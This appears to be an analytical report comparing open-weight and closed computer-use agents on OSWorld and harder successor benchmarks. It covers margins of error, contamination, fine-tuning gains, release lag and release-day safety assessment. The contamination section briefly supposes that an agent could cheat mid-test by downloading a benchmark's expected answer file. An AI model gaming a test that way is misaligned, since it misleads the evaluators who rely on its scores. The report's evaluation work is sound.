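The reasoning setting can matter as much as the budget. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at low and medium effort with everything else unchanged. At medium effort, the score rose from 33.6% to 57.6% and the average time fell from 492 seconds to 268. At low effort the model wrote less at each step but repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations, so it needed many more steps.

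No harness is best in every case. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% when the team connected it directly and 75.6% in OpenAI's Codex harness. At medium effort, it scored 75.6% with the direct connection and 67.6% in Codex. Taking screenshots too early can also slow an agent down. When the team built a faster connection to the virtual machine, GPT-6 Astra went from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds per task. Screenshots sometimes arrived before the program had reacted, so the agent had to wait and look again.

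The largest recent difference is between two scores for Claude Opus 5, 83.4% in its official run and 93.5% in the harness described in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Huawei's openJiuwen Team, 2026). The harness first inspects the machine without changing anything and gives the model notes on how each application works. It also warns about unsaved work, blocks repeated failures and returns a new picture of the window after each action.

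The team describes the two runs as having the same model and the same 100-step budget, and attributes the ten-point gap to the harness. However, its agent could also run shell commands and edit files directly, and neither counted toward the 100 steps. The official run did not have these tools. This difference seems to have mattered, because the score rose by 20.8 points on operating-system tasks, which suit typed commands, but by only 0.1 on Chrome tasks. The team tested its harness without various other parts, but never without the commands, so their share of the gain is unknown. Each score also comes from a single run, although scores normally vary by far less than ten points between runs.

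### How much could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that people might give an agent, and a different sample would give a different score. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the usual approximation for the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 361 OSWorld tasks has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 361), or about 4.1 percentage points. The same score has a margin of 7.3 points on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 6.3 points on WindowsAgentArena's 154. An agent that scores 80% on AndroidWorld could plausibly have a true success rate from 73% to 87% on similar tasks.

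An agent's score varies less across repeated runs of the same test than it would if every task were equally hard, because most tasks are either easy or hard for that agent on every attempt. In five runs on 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If it had the same 90.8% chance of success on every task, the standard deviation would have been about 4.1 points. Repeated runs therefore show how consistent an agent is on these tasks, but not how well it would do on others.

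AndroidWorld's random values add another source of variation. Rawles and colleagues gave their agent 20 attempts at each of several tasks. The agent seemed incapable of some tasks with one fixed set of values but could often complete them with other values.

The human rates have margins too. To compare two independent scores, p₁ from n₁ tasks and p₂ from n₂, the margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

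Applied to the leading open-weight models, it gives:

| Benchmark | Model | Difference from the human rate | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld | Kimi K2.6 | 0.7 points above | ± 6 |
| OSWorld | Holo3-35B-A3B | 8.0 points above | ± 6 |
| AndroidWorld | Holo4-27B | 5.1 points above | ± 10 |
| WindowsAgentArena | UI-Mate-27B | 8.3 points below | ± 10 |

Only Holo3's lead over people is larger than its margin of error. Holo4-27B may be no better than people on phone tasks, and UI-Mate-27B may be no worse than people on Windows. These margins are somewhat too wide because the people and the models did mostly the same tasks, but they don't account for differences between testers. With only one tester on Windows, those differences could easily be the larger source of error.

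Two agents that did the same tasks can be compared more precisely. Suppose agent A solves 25 tasks that B fails, B solves 11 that A fails, and they get the same result on the other 325. A leads by 14 tasks, or 3.9 points. Only the 36 tasks on which they differ matter, and the margin is

1.96 × √(25 + 11 − 14²/361) / 361

or about 3.2 points. If A scored 84% and B 80%, treating the two results as independent would give a margin of 5.6 points, and the lead would look like chance. This method needs the result on each task as well as the total, and Xie and colleagues publish the records of official runs, so anyone can apply it to them.

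### Test tasks in the training data

OSWorld's instructions, checks and reference files have been public since 2024. Epoch AI rates the risk that they have affected models' scores as medium.

Some developers have deliberately trained on benchmark tasks and said so, as with DART-GUI-7B and UI-Voyager. Others take steps to avoid it. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), for example, tests only on tasks it did not use as model solutions when generating training data. Accidental exposure is harder to avoid. A developer that collects large amounts of web text may pick up the tasks from the benchmark's public code, or successful solutions from the published records of official runs. Many tasks also began as questions on public forums, and a model may have read the answers. Learning from those answers is less of a problem, because the same knowledge would help a real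 user.

Because the virtual machine is connected to the internet, an agent could also cheat during the test by finding the public dataset and downloading the expected finished file. Epoch AI knew of no case of this happening.

Knowledge of the tasks can also enter through the harness. The openJiuwen team wrote most of its working rules in response to failures it had observed, but phrased them in general terms. When it removed the application notes and the initial inspection, the agent no longer passed two operating-system tasks because it lacked the right conventions. In one, "the current directory" had to mean the folder open in the terminal. The rule is reasonable, but if the team learned it from failures on OSWorld itself, the 93.5% partly reflects practice on the test.

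A simple calculation shows how much leakage it would take to change the picture. If an agent would honestly solve a share p of tasks and has memorized a random share m, its score will be

p + m(1 − p)

because memorizing a task helps only if the agent would otherwise have failed it. Raising a score from 70% to 80% would require memorizing a third of the benchmark, or about 120 tasks. Raising it from 80% to 82% would take only a tenth, or about 36 tasks. Accidental exposure to a few tasks can't explain the rise from 5% to over 80% in the open-weight series, but it could decide which of two leading models comes first. Deliberate training is more worrying, since a developer could concentrate on the tasks its model fails.

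In official runs, XLANG Lab runs the agent itself, so the developer can't alter the tasks, loosen the checks or exceed the step budget. The developer must also disclose the agent's code, and a downloaded answer would probably be visible in the published records. These safeguards are weaker when a trusted institution submits its own records, and Yutori's copy of the leaderboard doesn't show which entries were submitted that way.

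An official run can't show what was in a model's training data. The rules let a developer keep the model behind an online service, and even downloadable weights don't come with a list of training examples. But open weights make it easier for anyone to run the same model on reworded tasks or new files, as often as they like, and see whether its score falls.

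## Where the gains came from, and the lag behind closed models

Open-weight scores on OSWorld rose partly because some teams took weights that another company had released and trained them further. The companies that released those weights also kept releasing better base models, so each new agent started from a higher score.

### What further training added

Comparing an agent with its base model gives a rough measure of what further training added. If the base model scores b% and the agent scores a%, then

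share of failures removed = (a − b) / (100 − b)

For OpenCUA-72B, this is (45.0 − 5.0) / (100 − 5.0), or 42%.

| Base model | Agent | Base score | Agent score | Gain in points | Failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | OpenCUA-32B | 3.9% | 34.8% | 30.9 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | OpenCUA-72B | 5.0% | 45.0% | 40.0 | 42% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | OpenCUA-A3B | 10.3% | 17.7% | 7.4 | 8% |
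| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | EvoCUA-8B | 30.6% | 46.1% | 15.5 | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | EvoCUA-32B | 41.0% | 56.7% | 15.7 | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Holo3-35B-A3B | 54.5% | 80.4% | 25.9 | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Holo3-122B-A10B (closed) | 58.0% | 78.9% | 20.9 | 50% |

Most of these pairings are certain. Xue and colleagues name the Qwen3-VL models as EvoCUA's starting points, and H Company names Qwen3.5 as the base of Holo3. The project page for *OpenCUA* lists Kimi-VL-A3B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B as starting points but gives none for the 72B agent. That agent's base is almost certainly Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is the same size and belongs to the same family as the 32B base, but the 32B pair is firmer evidence.

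The test set-ups differ more for the later pairs. XLANG Lab tested both models in each OpenCUA pair with 100 steps. If Alibaba's own score of 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B is more accurate than the official 5.0%, the gain falls to 36 points, still the largest in the table.

In the EvoCUA pairs, the base models had 100 steps and the agents only 50, so the table probably understates the gains. Xue and colleagues give the 32B gain as 15.1 points in their text, which would imply a base score of 41.6%, the official score of Qwen3-VL-Flash, a different model that Alibaba kept closed. But the paper's results table gives the base score as 41.0%, and the gains reported for the separate training stages add up to 15.7 points, so 41.0% is probably right.

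The Qwen3.5 base scores are Alibaba's own, taken from the score-tracking site LLM Stats, while XLANG Lab measured the score for Holo3-35B-A3B. H Company's own figure of 77.8% for Holo3 would make the gain 23.3 points. H Company credits its training for the improvement, but XLANG Lab has no official result for the base model, so a better harness could account for some of it.

A moderate improvement at each step can produce gains this large. OpenCUA also tested models on 100 recorded tasks, counting any of several reasonable actions as correct at each step. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 64.8% of the steps right and OpenCUA-32B got 79.1%. At those rates, an agent that never recovers from a mistake would finish 1.3% and 9.6% of ten-step tasks, respectively (0.648¹⁰ and 0.791¹⁰). The 14-point lead per step would become a sevenfold lead on whole tasks, not far from the ninefold lead on OSWorld. The recorded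 tasks came from the same collection as OpenCUA's training data, which gave OpenCUA-32B an advantage. Even so, the base model chose a good next step far more often than one would expect from its 3.9% score on OSWorld.

### Does the gain shrink as base models improve?

The best open-weight agents built on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 scored 40.0, 15.7 and 25.9 points higher than their base models, and removed 42%, 27% and 57% of those models' failures. The gain in points must eventually shrink as base models improve, because a model that already scores 54.5% can gain at most 45.5 points, but it has not declined steadily so far. Measured by the share of failures removed, the strongest base model, Qwen3.5, benefited most.

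Three generations are too few to establish a trend, especially since the training methods also changed. OpenCUA learned from recordings, EvoCUA mostly from its own attempts, and Holo3 partly from generated business software. Better methods may have made up for having fewer easy improvements left.

The choice of method matters, because two teams that started from Qwen3-VL-8B got different results. Step-GUI-8B scored 40.2%, a gain of 9.6 points, while EvoCUA-8B gained 15.5 points. The step budgets differed and the teams may have had different amounts of computing power, so Xue and colleagues go too far in saying that this comparison strictly isolates the effect of their training. It still shows that one team's result may be well below what another could get from the same weights.

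Teams can also build on each other's training. Xue and colleagues applied their method to OpenCUA-72B, and the gains they report for its stages total 10.7 points. That would bring the agent to about 56%, roughly level with EvoCUA-32B, although no official result confirms this score. If it is right, weights that scored 5% when Alibaba released them in January 2025 could support an agent that finished more than half the tasks a year later.

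### What better base models added

Alibaba's models of around 30 billion parameters improved quickly without help from other teams. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 3.9% after its release in March 2025, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 41.0% late that year, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.2% in early 2026. This 52-point rise in about a year is larger than any agent's gain over its base model in the table.

A "base model" may already have had computer-use training. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-VL on screenshots and recorded tasks before releasing it, so some of the improvement in later Qwen models may have come from the same kinds of training that other teams were adding to the earlier ones.

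Because of this overlap, the total rise can't be divided cleanly between better base models and further training. Holo3-35B-A3B scored 75.4 points more than Qwen2.5-VL-72B. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the intermediate model, 49.5 of those points came from a better base model and 25.9 from further training. With OpenCUA-72B as the intermediate model, further training had already produced 40.0 points by October 2025, and newer base models and methods together added the other 35.4. Both calculations are correct, and both sources contribute substantially in each.

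Large general models often have no separate agent to compare. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI included operating-system screenshots in the model's main training on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The team then fine-tuned the model on text alone, because adding human-designed examples of working with images made it generalize less well. Subsequent reinforcement learning on visual tasks also improved its text scores, for example from 84.7% to 86.4% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Kimi K2.5 scored 63.3% on OSWorld, but how much of that came from computer-use training and how much from general improvement is unknown.

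### Smaller models for the same score

In January 2026, EvoCUA-8B scored 46.1% with 8 billion parameters, slightly above the 45.0% that OpenCUA-72B scored in October 2025 with 72 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, EvoCUA-8B's weights take up 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with 144 for OpenCUA-72B. At 4 bits, the figures are 4 and 36 gigabytes, so the compressed EvoCUA-8B weights fit on an ordinary home graphics card.

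Even smaller models soon came close to OpenCUA-72B. GUI-Owl-1.5-2B, with one thirty-sixth as many parameters, scored 43.5% in its developer's tests in early 2026. Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 63.3% in January 2026, and by August the 9B version of UI-Mate had scored higher, with 66.2% in Tencent's tests.

The small models are weaker than the large ones in other respects. EvoCUA-8B scored 62.1% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, down from 74.1% for its base model. GUI-Owl-1.5-2B falls well short of its 32B version on Windows. Choosing a small model is therefore less of a compromise for Ubuntu desktop tasks than for work across several operating systems.

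### How long open-weight models took to catch up

The calculation below measures the lag behind closed models. For each open-weight model that set a record on OSWorld-Verified, it counts the days between that model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the same rule to a general index of AI ability.

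Release dates matter here because XLANG Lab often tested models weeks after they came out. The dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 come from Epoch AI. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (MacRumors, 2026) gives the date for Claude Fable 5, and *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) gives the date for Kimi K3's weights. The date for EvoCUA-32B comes from the model's file name. The comparison excludes composite agents.

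| Open-weight record | Score | Released | First closed model to reach it | Released | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% | 3 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62.9%) | 29 September 2025 | 4 days |
| EvoCUA-32B | 56.7% | 5 January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62.9%) | 29 September 2025 | 98 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% | 27 January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 (66.3%) | 24 November 2025 | 64 days |
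| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 31 March 2026 | None at the time | – | None |
| Kimi K3 | 84.8% | 27 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (85.0%) | 9 June 2026 | 48 days |

The four-day lag for OpenCUA-72B is misleading. The first closed model with an official score above 45% raised Anthropic's best from 43.9% to 62.9%, which put it 17.9 points ahead of OpenCUA-72B. The lag could also grow to about a month if it were counted from the date that September when ByteDance reported 47.5% for UI-TARS-2, another closed model.

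Kimi K2.5's lag behind closed models depends on a difference of one or two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9%, 0.4 points lower, so under the strict rule Claude Opus 4.5 was the first closed model to match Kimi K2.5, and the lag is 64 days. If the two near-equal scores count as a tie, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first, and the lag is 120 days.

No earlier closed model was ahead of the open-weight Holo3 when H Company released it. The closed 122B version, released at the same time, set the state of the art at 78.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0%. A closed model had passed Holo3's official score by 9 June at the latest, when Claude Fable 5 came out. Among general models, the next open-weight release was Kimi K2.6, which came out 46 days after GPT-5.4 and scored 73.1%.

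The calculated lag can also be too short if an earlier closed model could have reached the same score with a better harness but no one published that result. In the Kimi Team's own tests, GPT-5.2 scored only 8.6% on OSWorld-Verified and Gemini 3 Pro 20.7%, although both were among the leading models of late 2025. These scores probably reflect the set-up as well as the models.

Kimi K3's short lag led to a dispute about how Moonshot AI had built it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said on 22 July that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable 5, meaning it had trained Kimi K3 on that model's outputs. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said that a few weeks was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 less than six weeks after Claude Fable 5 came out. This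 timing supports Hancock's objection, but it doesn't rule out limited use of Claude Fable 5's outputs late in training or the use of older Claude models.

### How this compares with general estimates

Estimates based on a wider range of abilities are mostly longer:

- Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind on release, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 175 days.
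- Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can handle.
- In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

One reason for the difference is that the OSWorld figures measure the lag on the day of release, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. Kimi K3's 84.8% was still the highest published OSWorld score for an open-weight model that day, 177 days after the release of Claude Fable 5. The same score was therefore seven weeks behind when Kimi K3 was released and nearly six months behind on 3 December. Kimi K3.1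 Pro may have closed some of that gap, but it has no published OSWorld score.

Kimi K3 also seems to be better at operating computers than at the average task. Its 95-day lag on Raschka's index goes back to 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 5.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OSWorld-Verified, so the first closed model to match it on that benchmark came out later and the lag is shorter.

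Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test such as OSWorld, deliberately or not, which could explain the difference. The private tests may also have covered different skills.

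These estimates cover only models the public can use. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### Why a nearly solved test can hide a lag

A benchmark can't measure further improvement on tasks that a model already completes, and faulty tasks may prevent any model from scoring 100%. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are faulty and no agent can pass them, so the highest possible score is 90%. An open-weight model that completes 95% of the sound tasks will score 85.5%, and a closed model that completes 99% of them will score 89.1%. The open-weight model is only 3.6 points behind, even though it fails sound tasks five times as often.

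If a closed model's developer had needed six months to get from 95% to 99%, a good run for the open-weight model and a bad run for the closed one could remove most of that four-point difference and make a six-month lag look like a few weeks. The same luck would matter less in the middle of the scale, where six months of progress might add 20 or 30 points.

Kimi K3's scores show signs of this. On OSWorld-Verified it was 0.2 points behind Claude Fable 5 and 1.8 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but on the harder OSWorld 2.0 it was 7.8 points behind Claude Fable 5 and 4.3 behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The lag in days doesn't show this change, because the rule compares Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 on the older test and gives a lag of at least 48 days on the newer one as well. When the lag is short, the gap in points on a harder test is therefore a useful check. To deal with this problem, SemiAnalysis compares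 open and closed models in separate eras, using benchmarks that were important at the time.

### What this means for a safety assessment on release day

A developer that tests its model on release day measures only what the model can do before others have worked on it. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba's online version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out on 25 February 2026. The model scored 54.5% on OSWorld, well below the human rate of 72.36%. H Company released Holo3-35B-A3B, which was built on Qwen's weights, 34 days later, and it scored well above the human rate. A February assessment would have been accurate about Alibaba's model, but by the end of March it would have understated what people could do with its weights, and Alibaba could not have withdrawn the copies already downloaded.

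The delay between a base model and a much better agent built on it used to be longer. OpenCUA-72B appeared more than eight months after its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. H Company had built computer-use agents before Qwen3.5 came out, so it could presumably adapt an existing training process. Other companies that have one can do the same with the next base model.

An assessor can roughly allow for gains from further training after release. If that training removes 27% to 57% of a model's failures, as it did for EvoCUA-32B and Holo3-35B-A3B, a model that scores 60% on release could later reach 71% to 83%. This range is based on very few agents. For OpenCUA-A3B, training removed only 8% of the base model's failures, while additional training by a second team could push a score above the range.

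A better approach is for the developer to train the model further and test the result before releasing the weights. The OpenCUA recordings and code are public, so the developer can build on them for a basic version of this. Tests that don't require further training can also reveal some of the hidden ability. Running the model several times on each task shows which tasks it finishes only sometimes, and those are the easiest to make reliable with later training. Testing the model with several harnesses would also help.

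Further training was expensive even for EvoCUA, and the cost limits who can do it. A small group is much more likely to train a model with 8 or 35 billion parameters than one with 2.8 trillion. Assessors therefore shouldn't assume that the largest model in a release will change most in ability.

Closed models can give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. MacRumors reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with conservative safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. Forty-eight days later, people could download Kimi K3, which had nearly the same OSWorld score, and run it without Anthropic's safeguards. Kimi K3 may have been less capable of cyberattacks, since Barry estimates a much longer lag in that field. But governments and companies that wait for the open-weight release before preparing may lose several weeks. Closed models gave no warning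 of Holo3's score, because none had reached it yet.

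## Harder tests and what they say about unattended work

People who leave an agent unattended want it to finish whole jobs, but the median OSWorld task takes only six actions. In 2026, three teams published harder desktop tests. OSWorld 2.0 has much longer tasks, OpenComputer covers more applications, and OSWorld-Pro adds unfamiliar versions of Linux. Three open-weight models that had exceeded the human success rate on OSWorld (Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3) scored 14 to 71 points lower on these tests than on OSWorld.

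### OSWorld 2.0: jobs that take people an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduces the successor to OSWorld, a benchmark of 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The team hosts its own copies of 31 web services, such as email, banking and team chat, so that changes to real websites can't break the tasks.

In one task, the agent must file an expense claim. It has to follow instructions in a PDF, fill in an old-fashioned web portal, and match receipts with emails and bank charges. Some of the employee's details appear only in an earlier report. A new email arrives while the agent is working and changes the claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about. An AI model plays the user and answers only from facts it has been given.

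Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which an agent meets every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it meets per task. Epoch AI charts binary completion, but Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, ranks agents by partial score because that score separates them better. Only binary completion resembles the success rate on the original OSWorld.

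XLANG Lab ran the first tests in June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps. MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 each finished five of the 108 tasks, or 4.6%, although they had scored 75.2% and 73.1% on OSWorld. The best closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6%.

Newer open-weight models have done much better. The table combines XLANG Lab's results with later ones from developers and from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark.

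| Model | Weights | Finished in full | Partial score | Who ran the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 4.6% | 22.1% | XLANG Lab |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | 4.6% | 22.3% | XLANG Lab |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open | 19.4% | 52.3% | Developer |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | 58.3% | Developer |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Open | 26.9% | 62.0% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab |
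| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 27.3% | 62.7% | Benchmark's partner |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | – | 66.1% | Developer |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Closed | 31.4% | 68.3% | Benchmark's partner |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Closed | 44.3% | 77.7% | Not stated |

Moonshot AI reports OSWorld 2.0 scores of 58.3% for Kimi K3 and 66.1% for Claude Fable 5 without saying which measure it used, but both are partial scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists them as partial scores, and Moonshot AI's 49.5% for GPT-5.5 matches XLANG Lab's partial score for that model. Other models with partial scores between 52% and 63% finished roughly 19% to 27% of the tasks, so Kimi K3 probably finished about a fifth or a quarter.

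MiniMax M3.1 Flash has the highest open-weight score in the table. It finished 29 tasks, 24 more than MiniMax M3. MiniMax announced the model on 19 October with a score of 61.7, which matches the partial score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. It released the weights on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). MiniMax M3 also has 428 billion parameters, so a larger total size can't explain the gain.

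Part of the gain may come from the test conditions. M3.1 Flash could send several actions in one step, while M3 sent one at a time. Allowing several actions per step raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 13.9% to 18.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 18.5% to 20.6%, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the 22-point rise.

The exact ranking is less certain. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with scores 13 points apart. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, and that some developers used only part of the August version. With 108 tasks, M3.1 Flash's score also has a margin of error of about 8 points from chance alone.

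By any of these figures, the agents leave a lot of work partly done. If M3.1 Flash met every checkpoint on 26.9% of tasks and averaged 62.0% overall, it met an average of about 48% of the checkpoints on the tasks it didn't finish. A partly completed expense claim may be harder to deal with than an untouched one, because someone has to find out which parts are right.

### OpenComputer and OSWorld-Pro

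*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used AI to generate 1,000 tasks across 33 desktop applications, together with the programs that grade them. Each task has about seven checks, and an agent must pass all of them to succeed. The table compares each model's results with its reported OSWorld score. The times are the average number of steps multiplied by the average time per step.

| Model | OSWorld | OpenComputer | Drop in points | Approximate time per task |
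| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 75.0% | 68.3% | 6.7 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 72.5% | 64.4% | 8.1 | 11 minutes |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 14.3 | 20 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 23.9 | 32 minutes |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 35.2 | 11 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 34.0 | 12 minutes |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 46.6 | 12 minutes |

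Kimi K2.6 kept most of its OSWorld success rate on OpenComputer, while the small models lost nearly all of theirs. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B trailed Kimi K2.6 by about 21 points on OSWorld and by 53 points on OpenComputer. Someone who chose the small model because of its OSWorld score would have greatly overestimated it.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, divides each of its 305 tasks into about nine subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. The tasks fall into three groups. One uses less common applications, another requires at least four applications per task, and the third replaces the usual Ubuntu desktop with other versions of Linux or other graphical interfaces.

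| Model | All tasks | Less common applications | Four or more applications | Other Linux desktops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16.7% | 32.5% | 11.0% | 1.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 40.2% | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.1% | 43.6% | 33.9% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 46.2% | 43.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 55.1% | 66.7% | 58.7% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 74.8% | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.5% |
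| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 77.7% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 68.4% |

The best open-weight model trails the best closed one by 22.6 points, a much wider gap than on OSWorld. Kimi K3's result is surprisingly low, given that its developer reports a score of 84.8% on OSWorld. Only 42% of Kimi K3's clicks made progress, compared with 83% for Qwen3.8-27B, a model about a hundredth the size.

The harness may have caused Kimi K3's failures. The model can become unstable without its earlier reasoning, and an error in converting coordinates would also put clicks in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues attribute MiniMax M3's similar failures to the model itself, which often missed basic targets such as the button that closes a window.

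MyPCBench uses a desktop set up as one person's computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 46 steps per task there, compared with 253 on OSWorld 2.0, so MyPCBench tests endurance less. Agents' Last Exam, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), has over 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields and lets agents use a terminal as well as the screen. Kimi K3 passed 28.3% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 29.6%, so the two models are nearly level when they can do much of the work in code.

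### Why the scores fell

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison finished any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

A larger step budget doesn't solve the problem. When XLANG Lab raised Kimi K2.6's limit from 300 steps to 500, the model's partial score rose from 14.4% to 22.1%, but it still finished only five tasks. Agents often lost track of requirements or missed new information. In a purchasing task, for example, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the approved suppliers again. Agents tended to continue with their original plan, and they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from or repairing mistakes.

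Length can't fully explain the drop in scores. GPT-5.4 needed only 19 steps per task on OpenComputer, yet GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost 47 points there. Timing can also make short tasks hard. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up moves while the agent is deciding where to click, so the agent clicks where the close button used to be. Kimi K2.6 took 33 seconds per step on OpenComputer, so it would have little chance of hitting a moving target.

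Overfitting to OSWorld, or at least to its software, explains more of the fall for small models. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored 10.5 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B on OSWorld but 2.1 points lower on OpenComputer, so its advantage didn't extend to new applications. EvoCUA-8B led Qwen3.5-9B by 4.3 points on OSWorld and 3.1 on OpenComputer, which means its smaller advantage mostly carried over. But Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, still lost 34 points, so specialised training can't be the only reason small models did badly.

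The results on other Linux desktops are good evidence that familiarity matters. Every open-weight model scored lowest there, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher there than on either of the other groups, so the tasks can't simply have been harder for every agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers have little commercial reason to train on rare desktops, so models see mostly standard Ubuntu.

When Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, it noted that most people use Windows and Microsoft Office, but suspected that the mismatch was not a big problem because skills transfer to some extent and major developers probably train on every available system. It thought OSWorld scores might even understate ability on more popular software. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this view fairly well, but MiniMax M3's don't. MiniMax M3 finished 40.2% of the tasks in less common applications and only 10.1% of those on other desktops.

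Stricter grading matters too, since an agent can do most of a long task correctly and still get no credit for completing it. MiniMax M3 met only 22.3% of checkpoints on OSWorld 2.0, so even with partial credit it would score far below its 75.2% on OSWorld. Grading makes a larger difference for M3.1 Flash, which met 62.0% of checkpoints but completed 26.9% of tasks.

Faulty grading is a less likely cause. XLANG Lab had two people work through every OSWorld 2.0 task from start to finish and removed tasks that remained unclear. AI wrote OpenComputer's checks. Wei and colleagues found 76 errors in the early checks by testing them on 450 trial tasks, and their system fixed 68. The final checks agreed with human graders on 113 of 120 tasks. Errors at that rate couldn't account for a drop of 35 or 47 points.

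OSWorld-Pro uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge, which could have favoured OpenAI's models. However, the judge agreed with human graders on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% on which people agreed with each other, and it scored four other models higher than itself.

### From one task to ten

If an agent succeeds on 85% of tasks and the results are independent, it will complete all of ten tasks about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰ = 0.197). To have a 90% chance of completing all ten, it would need to succeed on about 99% of tasks.

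One person's tasks are unlikely to be independent in practice. An agent that can enter one invoice from a supplier can probably enter the next nine, while one that misreads the date format may get all ten wrong. If the success rate p varies between kinds of task, the chance of completing k tasks of the same randomly chosen kind is the average of pᵏ, which is at least as high as the kth power of the average p.

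Suppose the agent always succeeds on half the kinds of task and succeeds 70% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 85%, but its chance of completing ten tasks of one kind is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.51

The expected number of failures is 1.5 in ten in both cases, but in the second case the failures are concentrated in certain kinds of work. This helps a user who finds out which kinds those are and doesn't give them to the agent, but otherwise it can result in a whole batch of wrong invoices.

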